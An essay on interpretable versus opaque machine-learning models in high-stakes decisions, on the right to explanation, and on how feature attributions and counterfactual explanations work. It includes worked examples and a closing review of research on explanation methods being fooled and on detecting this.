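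CORELS itself makes a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. It searches for the list of rules with the lowest value of

error rate + λ × number of rules

where λ (lambda) is how much accuracy the designer will give up to have one rule fewer. Suppose λ is 0.01. A list of three rules that is wrong about 34% of the training cases scores 0.34 + 0.03 = 0.37. A list of ten rules that is wrong about 30% of them scores 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40, so CORELS prefers the shorter list although it makes more mistakes. Rudin's point is that for records of this kind, designers usually have to give up very little.

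The reason may be that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Researchers call these models the Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. A lender, for example, might predict defaults equally well from missed payments or from overdrafts, because the same customers tend to have both. Rudin argues that when this set is large, it often contains at least one interpretable model. A blog post about Rudin's paper *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019) suggests first training a deep neural network, which is comparatively quick, to find out how accurate a model of the data can be. If the results are good, it is worth spending time looking for an interpretable model that matches them.

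A large set of accurate models is a good reason to search for one that people can follow, but the set may not contain one. The search is also difficult in general, although CORELS took less than a minute with the Florida data.

Looking for an explainable model sometimes improves accuracy. Rudin helped to predict failures in New York's electrical grid from messy records, some about cables from the 1890s. When the team ran different algorithms on the same data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. The team gained much more by examining its models, which revealed errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data were produced. After several rounds of corrections, the most accurate models were simple ones.

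One successful project cannot show how common this is. Researchers writing in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's publication, describe a broader comparison in which they tested both kinds of model on nearly 100 standard datasets from areas such as pricing, medical diagnosis and bankruptcy. For almost 70% of the datasets, they could use a more explainable model without losing accuracy. For about 30% they could not, and an agency won't know which group its own data belong to until it has tried both kinds of model. Like Rudin, Babic and Cohen (2023) distrust post-hoc explanations, but they accept that an interpretable model is sometimes less accurate, in medicine and elsewhere. They want institutions to face that loss of accuracy openly.

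The case is weaker for images and text. The colour of one pixel, unlike age, means nothing by itself, so a short list of rules about pixels would be useless. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, but cites image-recognition networks whose workings people can partly follow as evidence that even here interpretability need not reduce accuracy much. However, people cannot work out these networks' answers by hand, as they can with the three rules about arrests. Rudin's argument also predates the large language models that now read medical notes and discuss symptoms, tasks on which a short list of rules cannot seriously compete.

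Both sides in this dispute assume that people understand simple models better. Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues tested that assumption with public policy models in *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022). They judged explainability by how well people who had to work with the models could understand them, rather than by the type of model, partly using tasks with objectively measurable results. They found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, but they also did not find that interpretable models were easier to understand. One possible reason is that extra information about a model confuses people, who then do worse on the tasks.

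This result complicates Rudin's argument for interpretable models. If officials understand an interpretable model no better than an opaque one with an explanation, its advantage must lie elsewhere, perhaps in letting auditors check its exact calculation. An explanation of an opaque model can be easy to understand and still misdescribe the model.

Commercial interests help explain why institutions buy opaque models even where simple ones would do. A company can license a secret formula for years, but it would struggle to charge for three rules that anyone can copy. Rudin adds that the company does not suffer when the formula is wrong, while a prisoner may serve extra years because of a typing error. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google used a company's proprietary model that rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities while people were finding ash on their cars, and outsiders could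 not find out why it gave that rating.

Rudin therefore proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to use an opaque model if an interpretable one performs equally well. A weaker proposal would only require organisations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate interpretable methods are. This may be more useful, because the ban would not help the health service, whose interpretable model is five percentage points worse, but with a duty to report, the service would learn the size of the gap before it bought anything.

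### What refusing an opaque system could cost

The gap can be much larger than five points when the alternative to an opaque system is a person. On 22 October 2026, Microsoft published a study of its diagnostic system MAI-DxO in *Science*, and Microsoft AI described the results in *Building Medical Superintelligence*. The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for the physicians, who had reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

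If these results carried over to real patients, a hospital that refused to use the system would give up 47 correct diagnoses in every hundred very hard cases and 33 in every hundred emergency cases. They may not carry over in full, because real patients forget things and describe their symptoms badly. A correct diagnosis also helps only if someone acts on it. But even a quarter of the advantage on very hard cases would be about 12 percentage points, more than twice the gap in the screening example.

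Because the system asks questions and orders tests, a doctor can also check which findings it had when it made a diagnosis, judge whether they support it, and order another test if they do not. *All you need is…. justification* (Muralidharan and Savulescu, 2026) describes a similar property, justifiability, which is an algorithm's ability to help people understand why its decision is correct. The paper argues that justifiability does more than transparency for fairness, trust and people's ability to contest decisions.

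Such a record leaves out how the system got from the findings to the diagnosis. An auditor would also have to compare many patients' records to tell whether the system orders fewer tests for some groups of patients than for others.

Results like these also fall under an exception that Zerilli and colleagues make to their own rule. They accept that a stricter standard for machines would probably be justified if AI became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people. Institutions adopt AI largely because they expect better decisions from it, so regulators could reasonably hold it to the level it can reach. MAI-DxO meets the accuracy condition, at least in simulation, though these scores don't measure discrimination. As a condition of using it, a hospital might therefore owe patients more testing and disclosure than it owes them for a doctor's diagnosis.

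### When a model fails unnoticed

London's comparison between AI systems and drugs is imperfect because aspirin works in much the same way from one hospital to the next, but a model may not. Huang and Grote explain that a test predicts how a model will perform in use only under certain conditions, including that the test has enough cases and that later cases resemble them. Rudin describes a neural network for reading X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared on some images. The word referred to the type of X-ray machine, not to what the image showed of the patient's body. A network that relies on such a clue can do well in tests and then fail at a hospital with different equipment.

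Suppose the health service takes its opaque model to a new site, where 200 out of another 10,000 people are ill. The model now detects only 80% of them, and nobody notices the drop. It misses 40 people, while the interpretable model would miss 30 if it still detected 85%. At the first site, the opaque model had missed ten fewer people than the interpretable one.

Whether the service should have chosen differently depends on how often this happens. If the opaque model fails in this way at one site in ten, it misses 22 people per site on average, which is still fewer than 30. The interpretable model would be the better choice only if the opaque one failed at more than half of all sites. Even this comparison favors the interpretable model, because simple models can also fail in new places. But with a simple model, a doctor who sees that a score depends on the type of scanner can object before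 the service uses it on anyone.

The service can also look for failures without understanding the model, but this is hard. Nobody normally looks for a disease in people the model has cleared, so the service would have to retest some of them. Among 1,000 chosen at random, it could expect to find about two ill people if the model was working as promised and about four if detection had fallen to 80%. Chance could easily produce that difference, so the service would need a much larger sample or have to wait until the people it had missed came back with symptoms.

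Some researchers whom Huang and Grote cite think explanations are useful here only as a sanity check. They prefer to prepare the data better or to use methods that flag cases unlike those the model learned from. Because these remedies also work for opaque models, the danger of unnoticed failure is a reason to try monitoring first, and to give up accuracy only where an institution cannot or will not monitor its model.

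### Accurate predictions of the wrong thing

Monitoring does not help if a model is good at predicting the wrong thing. Huang and Grote's example of health costs standing in for health needs comes from a 2019 study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, who found racial bias in an algorithm that health systems used to decide which patients needed extra help. The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Black patients tended to cost less than equally ill white patients, partly because they had less access to care, so the algorithm underestimated how much help they needed.

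Suppose two women are equally ill. One sees specialists regularly, and her care costs $8,000 a year. The other lives far from a clinic and misses appointments, so hers costs $5,000. A model that ranks patients for help by predicted cost can be accurate to the dollar for both women and still rank the second one lower, even though she already gets less care. Testing the model against past records would not reveal the problem, because the records contain the same costs.

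An interpretable model could make the same mistake. Doctors might follow every step of its calculation and find nothing wrong, because the error was choosing to predict costs. The three rules that matched COMPAS have a similar weakness, since they predict arrests, not crimes, and people in heavily policed neighbourhoods are more likely to be arrested for the same conduct.

To find this kind of error, an institution has to check whether the quantity it predicts measures what it cares about, which researchers call construct validation. It could compare predicted costs with a separate measure of illness, such as each patient's number of chronic conditions, and see whether equally ill patients receive similar scores. It can do this without knowing how the model works.

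## What is owed to the person a decision affects

A hospital that turns a patient away without saying why may wrong that patient even if its model is accurate and predicts the right thing. In 2009, Washington, D.C. tried to improve its schools by using a model called IMPACT to identify weak teachers. Teachers who lost their jobs because of it could not find anyone to tell them why. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it was unable to explain. Vredenburgh (2022) takes up her question in *The Right to Explanation* and argues that people in this position have a right to an answer.

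### The argument from self-advocacy

Vredenburgh treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do. Such limits burden decision-makers and sometimes other people too, so they need a strong defence. The argument has five steps:

1. Some institutions, such as courts and welfare agencies, have power over people who cannot realistically avoid them. Private lenders and employers can have this power too.
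2. People under such an institution have a strong interest in informed self-advocacy, which means being able to speak up for their own interests and to act on the institution's rules.
3. Secret or very complex rules threaten this ability, whether a computer or an office full of clerks applies them.
4. Explanations protect it better than other kinds of information do.
5. Explanations are cheap enough that nobody could reasonably refuse to bear the cost.

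Self-advocacy includes having a say in the rules, planning one's life around them and getting mistakes corrected. In Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial*, Josef K. can do none of this. He never learns what crime he is accused of, so he cannot obey the law or prove his innocence.

Different parts of self-advocacy need different explanations. To plan, a loan applicant needs to know the lender's rules and what generally helps people to repay. To dispute a refusal, she needs to know which rule the lender used, the main reasons for that rule, and why it applied to her. Vredenburgh does not usually ask for an account of what happened inside the model when it processed the application.

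### Kyle Behm's "red" score

In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled service jobs he was qualified for. Every application included a personality test, and every employer rejected him. None explained why, but a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder about 18 months earlier, though no employer had complained about his behaviour since then. His father, a retired lawyer, filed a complaint with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that handles job discrimination, arguing that the tests were discriminatory.

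At first, Behm's case seems to count against a right to explanation, because he never received one and a tip from a friend was enough for him to file a complaint. Audits can also produce evidence of unfairness, which is less burdensome for employers to provide than explanations.

Vredenburgh replies by imagining applicants like Kyle Behm whose fathers are not lawyers. Most of them would never have complained, because non-experts often cannot see what is wrong with the evidence in front of them. For instance, an applicant may learn that an employer rejected her because of her credit score. She is unlikely to know that the employer treats the score as a measure of trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful one. She needs to be told the employer's reason before she can see how weak it is.

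This is a good reply, but other applicants in Behm's position also lack a lawyer. If an employer had told them that the test measures patience and that patient people serve customers better, few would have known they had grounds for a complaint. Vredenburgh accepts that most people need help to use an explanation, and so includes free experts and advocates in the right to explanation.

### What the right would cost

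A simple explanation may leave out what a person needs, a detailed one may make sense only to specialists, and writing a separate one for each person would be too expensive. Vredenburgh therefore asks institutions only for a general description of their rules and the reasons for them, with experts on hand to help people use it.

When Indiana automated decisions about who qualified for welfare, people received notices that cited a "failure to cooperate" and had nobody to call. Previously, a caseworker could have told them which document or signature was missing. Someone who advises many applicants can also notice patterns that no single applicant would see, such as employers repeatedly rejecting qualified people after the same test.

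A general description of how a program works is sometimes enough to expose a mistake. An Australian program that looked for overpaid welfare benefits assumed that people earned their income evenly across the year. Suppose a fruit picker earns $26,000 in 13 fortnights of work and nothing in the other 13, when she claims benefits. The program assumes she earned $1,000 every fortnight, so it may send her a debt notice for benefits she was entitled to. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people like her could dispute their debts without knowing exactly how the program had handled their own files.

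The Australian method was easy to describe, but many models are not. For those, Vredenburgh relies partly on techniques that build a simpler model to imitate the complex one, though the imitation can be wrong. If no adequate description exists, what the right requires depends on what the institution distributes. When the stakes are high and it distributes punishments or entitlements, the right rules out systems that leave people unable to understand how to comply. When it distributes benefits for which people compete, rougher explanations are acceptable as long as they leave all applicants equally well placed. A welfare agency might therefore have to give up an accurate model, which is a bigger sacrifice than paying for advisers.

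### Whether there is such a right

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, doubts that institutions can provide the explanations people need. Suppose a bank refuses a mortgage because the applicant has no long-term loan history. Knowing this helps her if she wants to reapply, but it does not tell her whether the refusal was fair. The bank may regard a loan history as a sign of responsible borrowing, or the history may count only because richer people tend to have one. To judge the decision, she needs to know why loan history matters, and Taylor argues that a machine has no reasons to give.

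Taylor adds that a right to such explanations would subject banks and other institutions to far more scrutiny than actuaries or bank managers ever faced. It would be better to judge automated systems by their results. If a system consistently favours the rich, that is reason enough to object to it, however it works internally.

The comparison with a cloud fits the model better than it fits the bank, because someone at the bank chose to count loan history or to let a model determine what counts. The applicant can ask that person why. Taylor grants that a system may reflect its owner's reasons but points out that owners usually keep them secret. Since owners could disclose those reasons, their secrecy is grounds for demanding disclosure. Results are also a poor guide to a single case. A bank may treat every group equally and still refuse someone because it has confused her file with another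 customer's. Taylor leaves open how well a focus on results would protect individuals.

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) conclude in *No right to an explanation* that the right does not exist in most cases. They argue that, depending on the version, it would be superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or a worse way of getting what its defenders want. They also object that its defenders require more justification for automated decisions than for similar areas of science policy. This objection has less force against Vredenburgh, whose version of the right also covers decisions by human officials.

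Karlan and Kugelberg concede that an explanation is sometimes the only way to catch an unjustified decision, but they consider such cases too rare and scattered to support anything as weighty as a right. Vredenburgh also treats a right as weighty, telling Stanford HAI, a university research institute, that only a very high cost could excuse failing to provide what people have a right to. But it is hard to know how rare the cases that only an explanation would catch are, because people in Behm's position may never realise that they have grounds to complain, and then nobody will count them.

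Thomas Grote and Norbert Paulo raise a more practical objection. According to Huang and Grote, they argue that reading an algorithmic explanation correctly takes both statistical literacy and knowledge of the field, and that most people lack this combination. If a lender tells a man that his age contributed 40% to a refusal, he may wrongly conclude that a younger man with the same finances would have got the loan. This is a serious problem for technical explanations but a smaller one for the kind Vredenburgh wants, because nobody needs statistics to understand that an employer takes a bad credit score as a sign of dishonesty. An applicant may still need an expert to prove the employer wrong.

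### Duties that do not depend on self-advocacy

People might deserve an explanation even when they cannot use it to advocate for themselves. If a hospital denies a dying patient a treatment, she may have no time to appeal and no future decision to plan for, yet it would be strange to say that the hospital owes her no explanation.

In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue that institutional decision-makers owe people duties of consideration in how they reach decisions, and that using an opaque system sometimes violates these duties. The duties concern both what decision-makers believe and what they do. On this view, a manager may wrong a candidate by rejecting her over a low score without knowing what the score reflects, even if she never finds out. Obtaining an explanation afterwards would not undo the wrong. Grant and colleagues regard such a violation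 as a weighty reason against using opaque systems, though their view allows that stronger reasons could outweigh it.

Huang and Grote say that Dishaw (2025) also tries to base the right to an explanation on something more fundamental than self-advocacy. Dishaw holds that justifying an algorithmic decision requires conveying the reasons for that particular decision, whereas Huang and Grote use "justification" to refer to justifying the use of a model on everyone. The difference matters to the patient because a hospital may have good reasons for using a model but no good reasons for its decision about her. Kim and Routledge (2021), in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, base the right on trust instead.

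### Reasons instead of calculations

Another group of writers holds that an institution owes people reasons that justify its decision, and that a description of the model's calculation is no substitute. They think the debate has focused on the wrong thing. The title of Gillis and Simons (2019), *Explanation < Justification*, summarizes this view.

In 2018, Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas distinguished two problems with machine learning. A model is inscrutable if people cannot follow its rules, and nonintuitive if they can follow the rules but cannot see why those rules make sense. Suppose a lender refuses people who let their phone batteries run down, because such people have repaid less often in the past. A rejected applicant can understand this rule but may not see what her battery has to do with repaying a loan, and a fuller description of the model would not help her. Selbst and Barocas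 therefore want institutions to explain how they developed a model and why they made the choices they did. They also warn against relying on intuition to judge the rules, since machine learning is useful partly because it finds patterns that nobody expected.

In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) applies a similar idea to credit scoring. Górski uses a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, which is how someone reaches a conclusion, and the context of justification, which is how they defend it. Technical explanations describe only the context of discovery. A judge who relies on an expert witness cannot defend a ruling just by saying that the expert decided the matter. Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should meet the same standard.

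On this account, a bank justifying a decision would set out the facts of the case and the relevant terms of law and contract, and explain how they support the decision. It would say which kinds of data it used and why they were relevant, but could leave out the formulas and numerical weights. Górski calls technical explanations on their own a "regulatory fiction", because a lender can formally comply with the rules while the customer learns nothing she can use.

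Part of the evidence for this comes from a study of lawyers. They read texts in which an AI system had marked the passages that most influenced its classification, and were unsure what to make of them. This suggests that ordinary borrowers would struggle too, but it does not show that they would do better with a legal argument, since most borrowers, unlike lawyers, are unfamiliar with that form.

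*Justifiability and AI* compares the review of an automated decision to an appeal. An American appeal court normally asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, even if it suspects that she had other motives. The paper mentions an exception in a footnote. The appeal court would want to know if the trial judge had taken a bribe. A model that in effect refuses people because of their race resembles the bribed judge.

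The paper also shows how an institution's stated reason can turn out not to justify its decisions. Suppose a hospital treats the sickest flu patients first and later finds that it refuses Black patients four times as often as white ones. The reason still holds if the white patients really are sicker, but it may not if the hospital's tests tend to miss illness in Black patients. When an institution has to state its reasons, other people can check them in this way.

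Stated reasons are easy to produce, however. A bank might refuse one applicant because she has only £4,000 in savings and accept another with the same savings because he has a steady job. Each reason sounds sensible by itself, and only someone who compared many files would notice that the bank was stricter with one ethnic group. Large language models make the problem worse, because they can write a plausible defence of almost any decision. Górski sees this risk but still hopes to use the models to draft justifications, supported by a layer of logical rules. Even if the justifications were well drafted, an auditor would need to check that the bank applies the same reasons to everyone.

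### Reasons that citizens can share

Public bodies may also have to base their rules on public reason, meaning grounds that citizens can share despite their different religions and moral views. Many political philosophers, most famously John Rawls, have argued for this requirement. Huang and Grote cite Reuben Binns, who applied it to algorithms in 2018. In Binns's account, rules and decisions should rest on common principles, not on controversial claims that citizens could reasonably reject.

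A welfare agency that uses a model to look for fraud has to decide how suspicious a claim must look before it stops the payments. A low threshold catches more cheats but also leaves more honest people without money, and the agency cannot learn from data how many honest people it is acceptable to harm to catch one cheat. If officials set a low threshold because they think poor people are naturally dishonest, they rely on a belief that many citizens could reasonably reject. Even opponents of a low threshold can weigh reasons such as a limited budget and how quickly the agency restores payments after a mistake.

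These reasons also matter to people who never deal with the agency. Taylor describes Seth Lazar's argument that automated systems intensify existing relations of power, so the people who authorise that power must be able to tell whether officials use it legitimately. Strandburg (2019), in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools*, observes that debate has focused mainly on explanations for the people subject to decisions, and that some scholars criticise this for neglecting the public. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, argues that merely opening up a system, or telling people which changes would have altered a decision, leaves them dependent on experts and officials, and wants explanations that help the public scrutinise those in power.

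Vredenburgh would require an agency to state its rule and some of the reasons for it, but not to show that every citizen should find them reasonable. Karlan and Kugelberg reject a right to explanation based on public reason, along with the other versions. The public-reason argument explains well what makes the agency's threshold acceptable, but it barely addresses mistakes in individual cases. A woman whose file contains somebody else's income has a complaint even if every citizen accepts the rule.

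### One patient, two refusals

*Justifiability and AI* describes a simple hypothetical program that ranks patients waiting for organs. It gives proper weight to medically sensible factors, but also lowers the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car. Suppose this program puts a patient called Tom 57th in the queue for a kidney, too low to get one in time. The hospital can give him a complete and true account of the calculation, including the points he lost for his car, but the decision is still indefensible.

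The description is still useful because Tom can use it to discover the rule and object to it. He would find this harder if the program deducted points for missed appointments instead. Missed appointments may only show that he lives far from the hospital, even though they seem like a reasonable way to predict whether a patient will look after a new kidney. To challenge the deduction, Tom would need to know what the hospital thinks missed appointments measure, which he cannot learn from the arithmetic.

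Now suppose that an opaque model ranks Tom 57th. The hospital cannot trace the calculation, but it can say that it ranks patients by how much they need a kidney and how likely a transplant is to succeed. It can also show that the model's rankings serve these aims and that the model doesn't underestimate the needs of any racial group. Tom has less to complain about than he did with the first program. If he could have only a full description of the calculation or good grounds for the ranking, he should prefer the grounds, because describing a bad rule does not make it better.

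The hospital can have good reasons to use the model and still rank Tom incorrectly. His record might list a heart disease he does not have, and without that entry the model might have ranked him seventh. Tom therefore also needs to see the facts about him that the model used, and to have a doctor who can correct them and change his place in the queue. The hospital can provide both without tracing the model's calculation.

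The model might also weigh correct facts badly, perhaps because few earlier patients had Tom's combination of illnesses. A doctor who examines him independently may notice that he needs a kidney more urgently than his rank suggests.

That opinion will help Tom only if someone can reverse the decision. Vredenburgh points out that people cannot use an explanation to overturn a refusal without an appeals process, and that an appeals process is of little use to people who cannot tell whether they should appeal.

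## What explanation methods can and cannot show

A person deciding whether to appeal an automated decision needs to know what information counted against her and whether it was true. If the model is opaque, the institution cannot find out what counted against her by inspecting it, so it uses a post-hoc method that feeds the model different inputs and compares the outputs. Two popular kinds are feature attribution, which divides an output among the inputs that contributed to it, and counterfactual explanation, which states which change in the inputs would have changed the decision.

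An invented example is small enough to check both by hand. A benefits agency decides whose claims to investigate with the formula

score = 2 × late reports + 3 × address changes + household size

and flags everyone who scores 12 or more. One claimant has two late reports, two address changes and a household of three. She scores 4 + 6 + 3 = 13, so the agency flags her. The average claimant, with one late report, one address change and a household of two, scores 7.

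### Feature attribution

The claimant scores 6 points more than average, and attribution divides those 6 points among the three features. A program starts with the average claimant's values and replaces them with hers, one at a time. Her extra late report adds 2 points, her extra address change adds 3, and her extra household member adds 1.

The order of the replacements makes no difference here, but it would if the features interacted. Suppose the agency added 2 more points for anyone with at least two late reports and at least two address changes. The claimant would then score 15, which is 8 above average. A program that replaced late reports first would attribute 2 points to late reports, but one that replaced address changes first would attribute 4, because the second late report would then trigger the extra points.

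Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing out the gains from cooperation, settle this by averaging over every possible order. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, compare the task to paying a company's employees according to how much profit each one adds to different teams. The formula is

φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>S ⊆ F∖{i}</sub> [ |S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

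where

- φ<sub>i</sub> (phi) is the attribution of feature i
- F is the set of all features, and |F| is how many there are (three, in the example)
- S is any group of features that leaves out i, including the empty group, and |S| is how many features it contains
- Σ means adding up the results for every such group
- v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have the claimant's values and all others have the baseline values, here the average claimant's
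- v(S ∪ {i}) is the output when feature i has her value too
- ! marks a factorial, so 3! = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, and 0! = 1.

The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With the extra rule, late reports add 2 points to the empty group (weight 1/3), 4 to address changes alone (1/6), 2 to household size alone (1/6) and 4 to both together (1/3). The weighted total for late reports is 3. Address changes get 4 and household size gets 1, so the three features total 8.

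*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which is based on Shapley values and is now one of the standard attribution methods. Lundberg and Lee proved that among methods that explain an output as a sum of contributions, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The contributions must add up to the model's output, a missing feature must get zero, and a feature's attribution must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. LIME, an older method, runs the model on many altered copies of a case and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME does not meet all three conditions with its usual settings.

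Their proof doesn't specify what to compare the claimant with, and Chen and colleagues show how much this choice can affect the attributions. In one of their examples, a model makes the same predictions whether its designers code men as 0 or as 1. If the baseline is zero for every feature, being male gets an attribution of 0 under one coding and −10 under the other. The benefits agency could similarly choose a different baseline, such as a typical flagged claimant, who might have three late reports, one address change and a household of three, and score 12. The claimant's attributions would then be −2, 3 and 0. These are as correct as the first set, but her late reports would now seem to count in her favour.

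A program can average over many people instead of using one baseline. If it draws the replacement values only from people who resemble the claimant, some credit goes to features that the model does not use but that correlate with ones it does. A claimant looking for discrimination could easily misread such a number. Exact calculation is also slow, because the number of groups doubles with each added feature. Three features form 8 groups and thirty form more than a billion, so programs usually estimate the values.

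### Counterfactual explanations

A claimant cannot learn from an attribution of 3 for address changes whether one fewer move would have changed the decision. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed telling people what difference in their circumstances would have changed the outcome. For example, a bank would tell an applicant that it refused her a loan because her income was £30,000, and that it would have approved the loan at £45,000. The three researchers meant such statements to help people understand a decision, contest it or do better next time without learning how the model works. The EU's highest court has since pointed to explanations of this kind.

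To find one, a program searches for the smallest change that produces the desired output:

arg min<sub>x′</sub> max<sub>λ</sub> [ λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′) ]

Here x is the person's actual inputs and x′ is an altered version. The model's output for the altered version is f(x′), and y′ is the output the person wants. The squared term is a penalty for missing that output, and λ (lambda) is the penalty's weight. The program raises λ until f(x′) is close enough to y′. The distance between the actual and altered inputs is d(x, x′), and "arg min" means the x′ that makes the whole expression smallest.

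Wachter and colleagues suggest measuring distance as

d(x, x′) = Σ<sub>k</sub> |x<sub>k</sub> − x′<sub>k</sub>| / MAD<sub>k</sub>

where k runs through the features, x<sub>k</sub> and x′<sub>k</sub> are the actual and altered values of feature k, and MAD<sub>k</sub> is its median absolute deviation, a measure of how far people's values typically lie from the median. Dividing by it makes a change in a feature that varies a lot count for less. This way of measuring also favours changing a few features and leaving the rest alone, which makes the result easier to explain.

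For the flagged claimant, the two methods give these results:

| Feature | Her record | Average | Attribution | Her score with one fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late reports | 2 | 1 | 2 | 11 |
| Address changes | 2 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Household members | 3 | 2 | 1 | 12 |

She would have been cleared with one fewer late report, one fewer address change, or two fewer people in her household. If late reports and address changes both have a median absolute deviation of 1, the first two changes are equally close to her actual record, and the formula provides no way to choose between them. If address changes varied less from person to person than late reports, the search would return the change in late reports.

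Wachter and colleagues tested the method on a neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades, and found that the results depended heavily on the distance measure. They asked what would have to change for a student to get an average prediction. With an unadjusted distance measure, the search raised one student's earlier grade average from 2.7 to 8.4, which is impossible on the usual American four-point scale. Once they adjusted for how much each feature varies, the grade average rose only to 2.9, and the entrance exam score rose from 18.3 to 34.1.

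The searches also changed Black students' race to white, which is evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one of the ways to change the result.

### When the record is wrong

Suppose the claimant moved only once but the agency recorded the move twice. With a correct record, she would have scored 10 and the agency would not have flagged her. If an official tells her that one fewer address change would have cleared her, she will notice the mistake because she knows how often she moved. If the official instead tells her that one fewer late report would have cleared her, which is also true, she may resolve to report on time and never discover the duplicate.

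The attributions help a little by showing that address changes contributed most, which may prompt her to ask about them. But she can't tell from "address changes: 3 points" how many moves the agency counted.

Huang and Grote examine how far counterfactuals help people contest decisions in general. By their standard, the information must justify a review but need not justify a reversal. The claimant who is told about her address changes can justify a review immediately, though she may need a tenancy agreement to get the flag removed. Huang and Grote then consider three ways a decision can go wrong.

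In discrimination cases, the right counterfactual can be powerful but may need supporting facts. Kyle Behm, the applicant with the "red" personality score, would have needed to know that a better score would have got him an interview. He would also have had to show that his score reflected his bipolar disorder and that the disorder did not affect his work. Another applicant with the same score might be unable to show this.

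Checking combinations of characteristics makes the search longer. A model that rejects a Black woman might also reject her if she were a white woman or a Black man, but accept her if she were a white man. Checking every combination of two characteristics with two values each takes three counterfactuals, and checking ten such characteristics takes 1,023.

A model that is accurate overall can also be wrong about one person because a pattern it has learned does not apply to him. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, whom a hospital's model rates as likely to develop chronic fatigue because he is vegan. The pattern is reasonable, since vegan diets often contain little iron and iron deficiency causes fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that in his case leaves him with too much iron. A counterfactual explanation, which tells him that the model would have rated him differently if he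 were not vegan, gives him grounds to object, provided he knows about iron in vegan diets, anaemia and his own condition, but many patients would not make the connection.

Counterfactuals are least effective at revealing errors in data or computation. Suppose a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records wrongly show a debt-to-income ratio above its limit, perhaps because of a clerical slip or an outdated figure. She would notice the error if the bank told her which ratio would have been low enough, since she can work out that hers is already below it. But such errors are more or less random, so nobody can ensure she receives that counterfactual. Huang and Grote recommend that the bank check its records with her directly.

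This is also the best remedy for the duplicated address change, at least when the agency holds only three facts about a person. When it holds more, Wachter and colleagues point out that someone may have to check tens of thousands of items. An attribution or a counterfactual can at least help them decide which to check first.

### Letting people ask their own questions

In all these cases, as with Kenji's job application, many counterfactuals are true and the institution usually picks one. Emily Sullivan and Atoosa Kasirzadeh use the term "explanation hacking" for when a decision-maker picks counterfactuals that serve its own interests. Requiring the institution to give the closest counterfactual would not prevent this, because someone still has to choose how to measure closeness. Huang and Grote argue that a person should be able to rely on any true counterfactual showing that a decision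 depended on something impermissible, even if a smaller change would also have altered the result.

Huang and Grote propose letting people query the model several times with their own counterfactuals. The claimant could ask what would have happened if she had moved once, and Behm could ask about his personality test and then about his race. People know things about themselves that no automated search would vary. Like Vredenburgh, they would also provide expert help, which would come from case workers who know the model and have seen earlier disputes. They suggest extending model cards, short documents that describe a model's performance, to list the features that usually matter most.

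The number of queries has to be limited, because with enough answers someone could reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people. If each answer included the benefits score, three queries would return 11, 10 and 12, and anyone who knew the score was a weighted sum could work out all three weights. For some public services, revealing the weights would do no harm. In fraud detection, it could help people avoid being flagged, and Huang and Grote expect that people who are already privileged would be best placed to exploit what they learn. They leave open how much harm is tolerable, and present the proposal as one way of supporting people for whom a single counterfactual would not be enough.

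### Explanations that misdescribe the model

The benefits score is so simple that its explanations are certain to be true, but an explanation of an opaque model can be convincing and wrong. Researchers call an explanation plausible if it seems reasonable to a reader and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) warns that in law an unfaithful explanation can make biased or arbitrary patterns look like principled reasoning.

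The best-known evidence comes from two experiments cited in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026). In 2018 David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola showed that explanations of single outputs are sensitive to which nearby cases a method uses. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues exploited the fact that two explanation methods, LIME and SHAP, test a model partly on artificial inputs that resemble no real person. They built models that discriminated against real people but behaved harmlessly on the artificial inputs, so the explanations pointed to harmless features.

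Discriminatory models can still be built to make SHAP and LIME give misleading explanations, but researchers have become better at detecting this. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeated the attack with models that decided only on a protected feature, such as race or sex, while SHAP or LIME presented irrelevant features as the most important. AXE, a new test for evaluating explanations, always gave the correct explanation a better score than the misleading ones.

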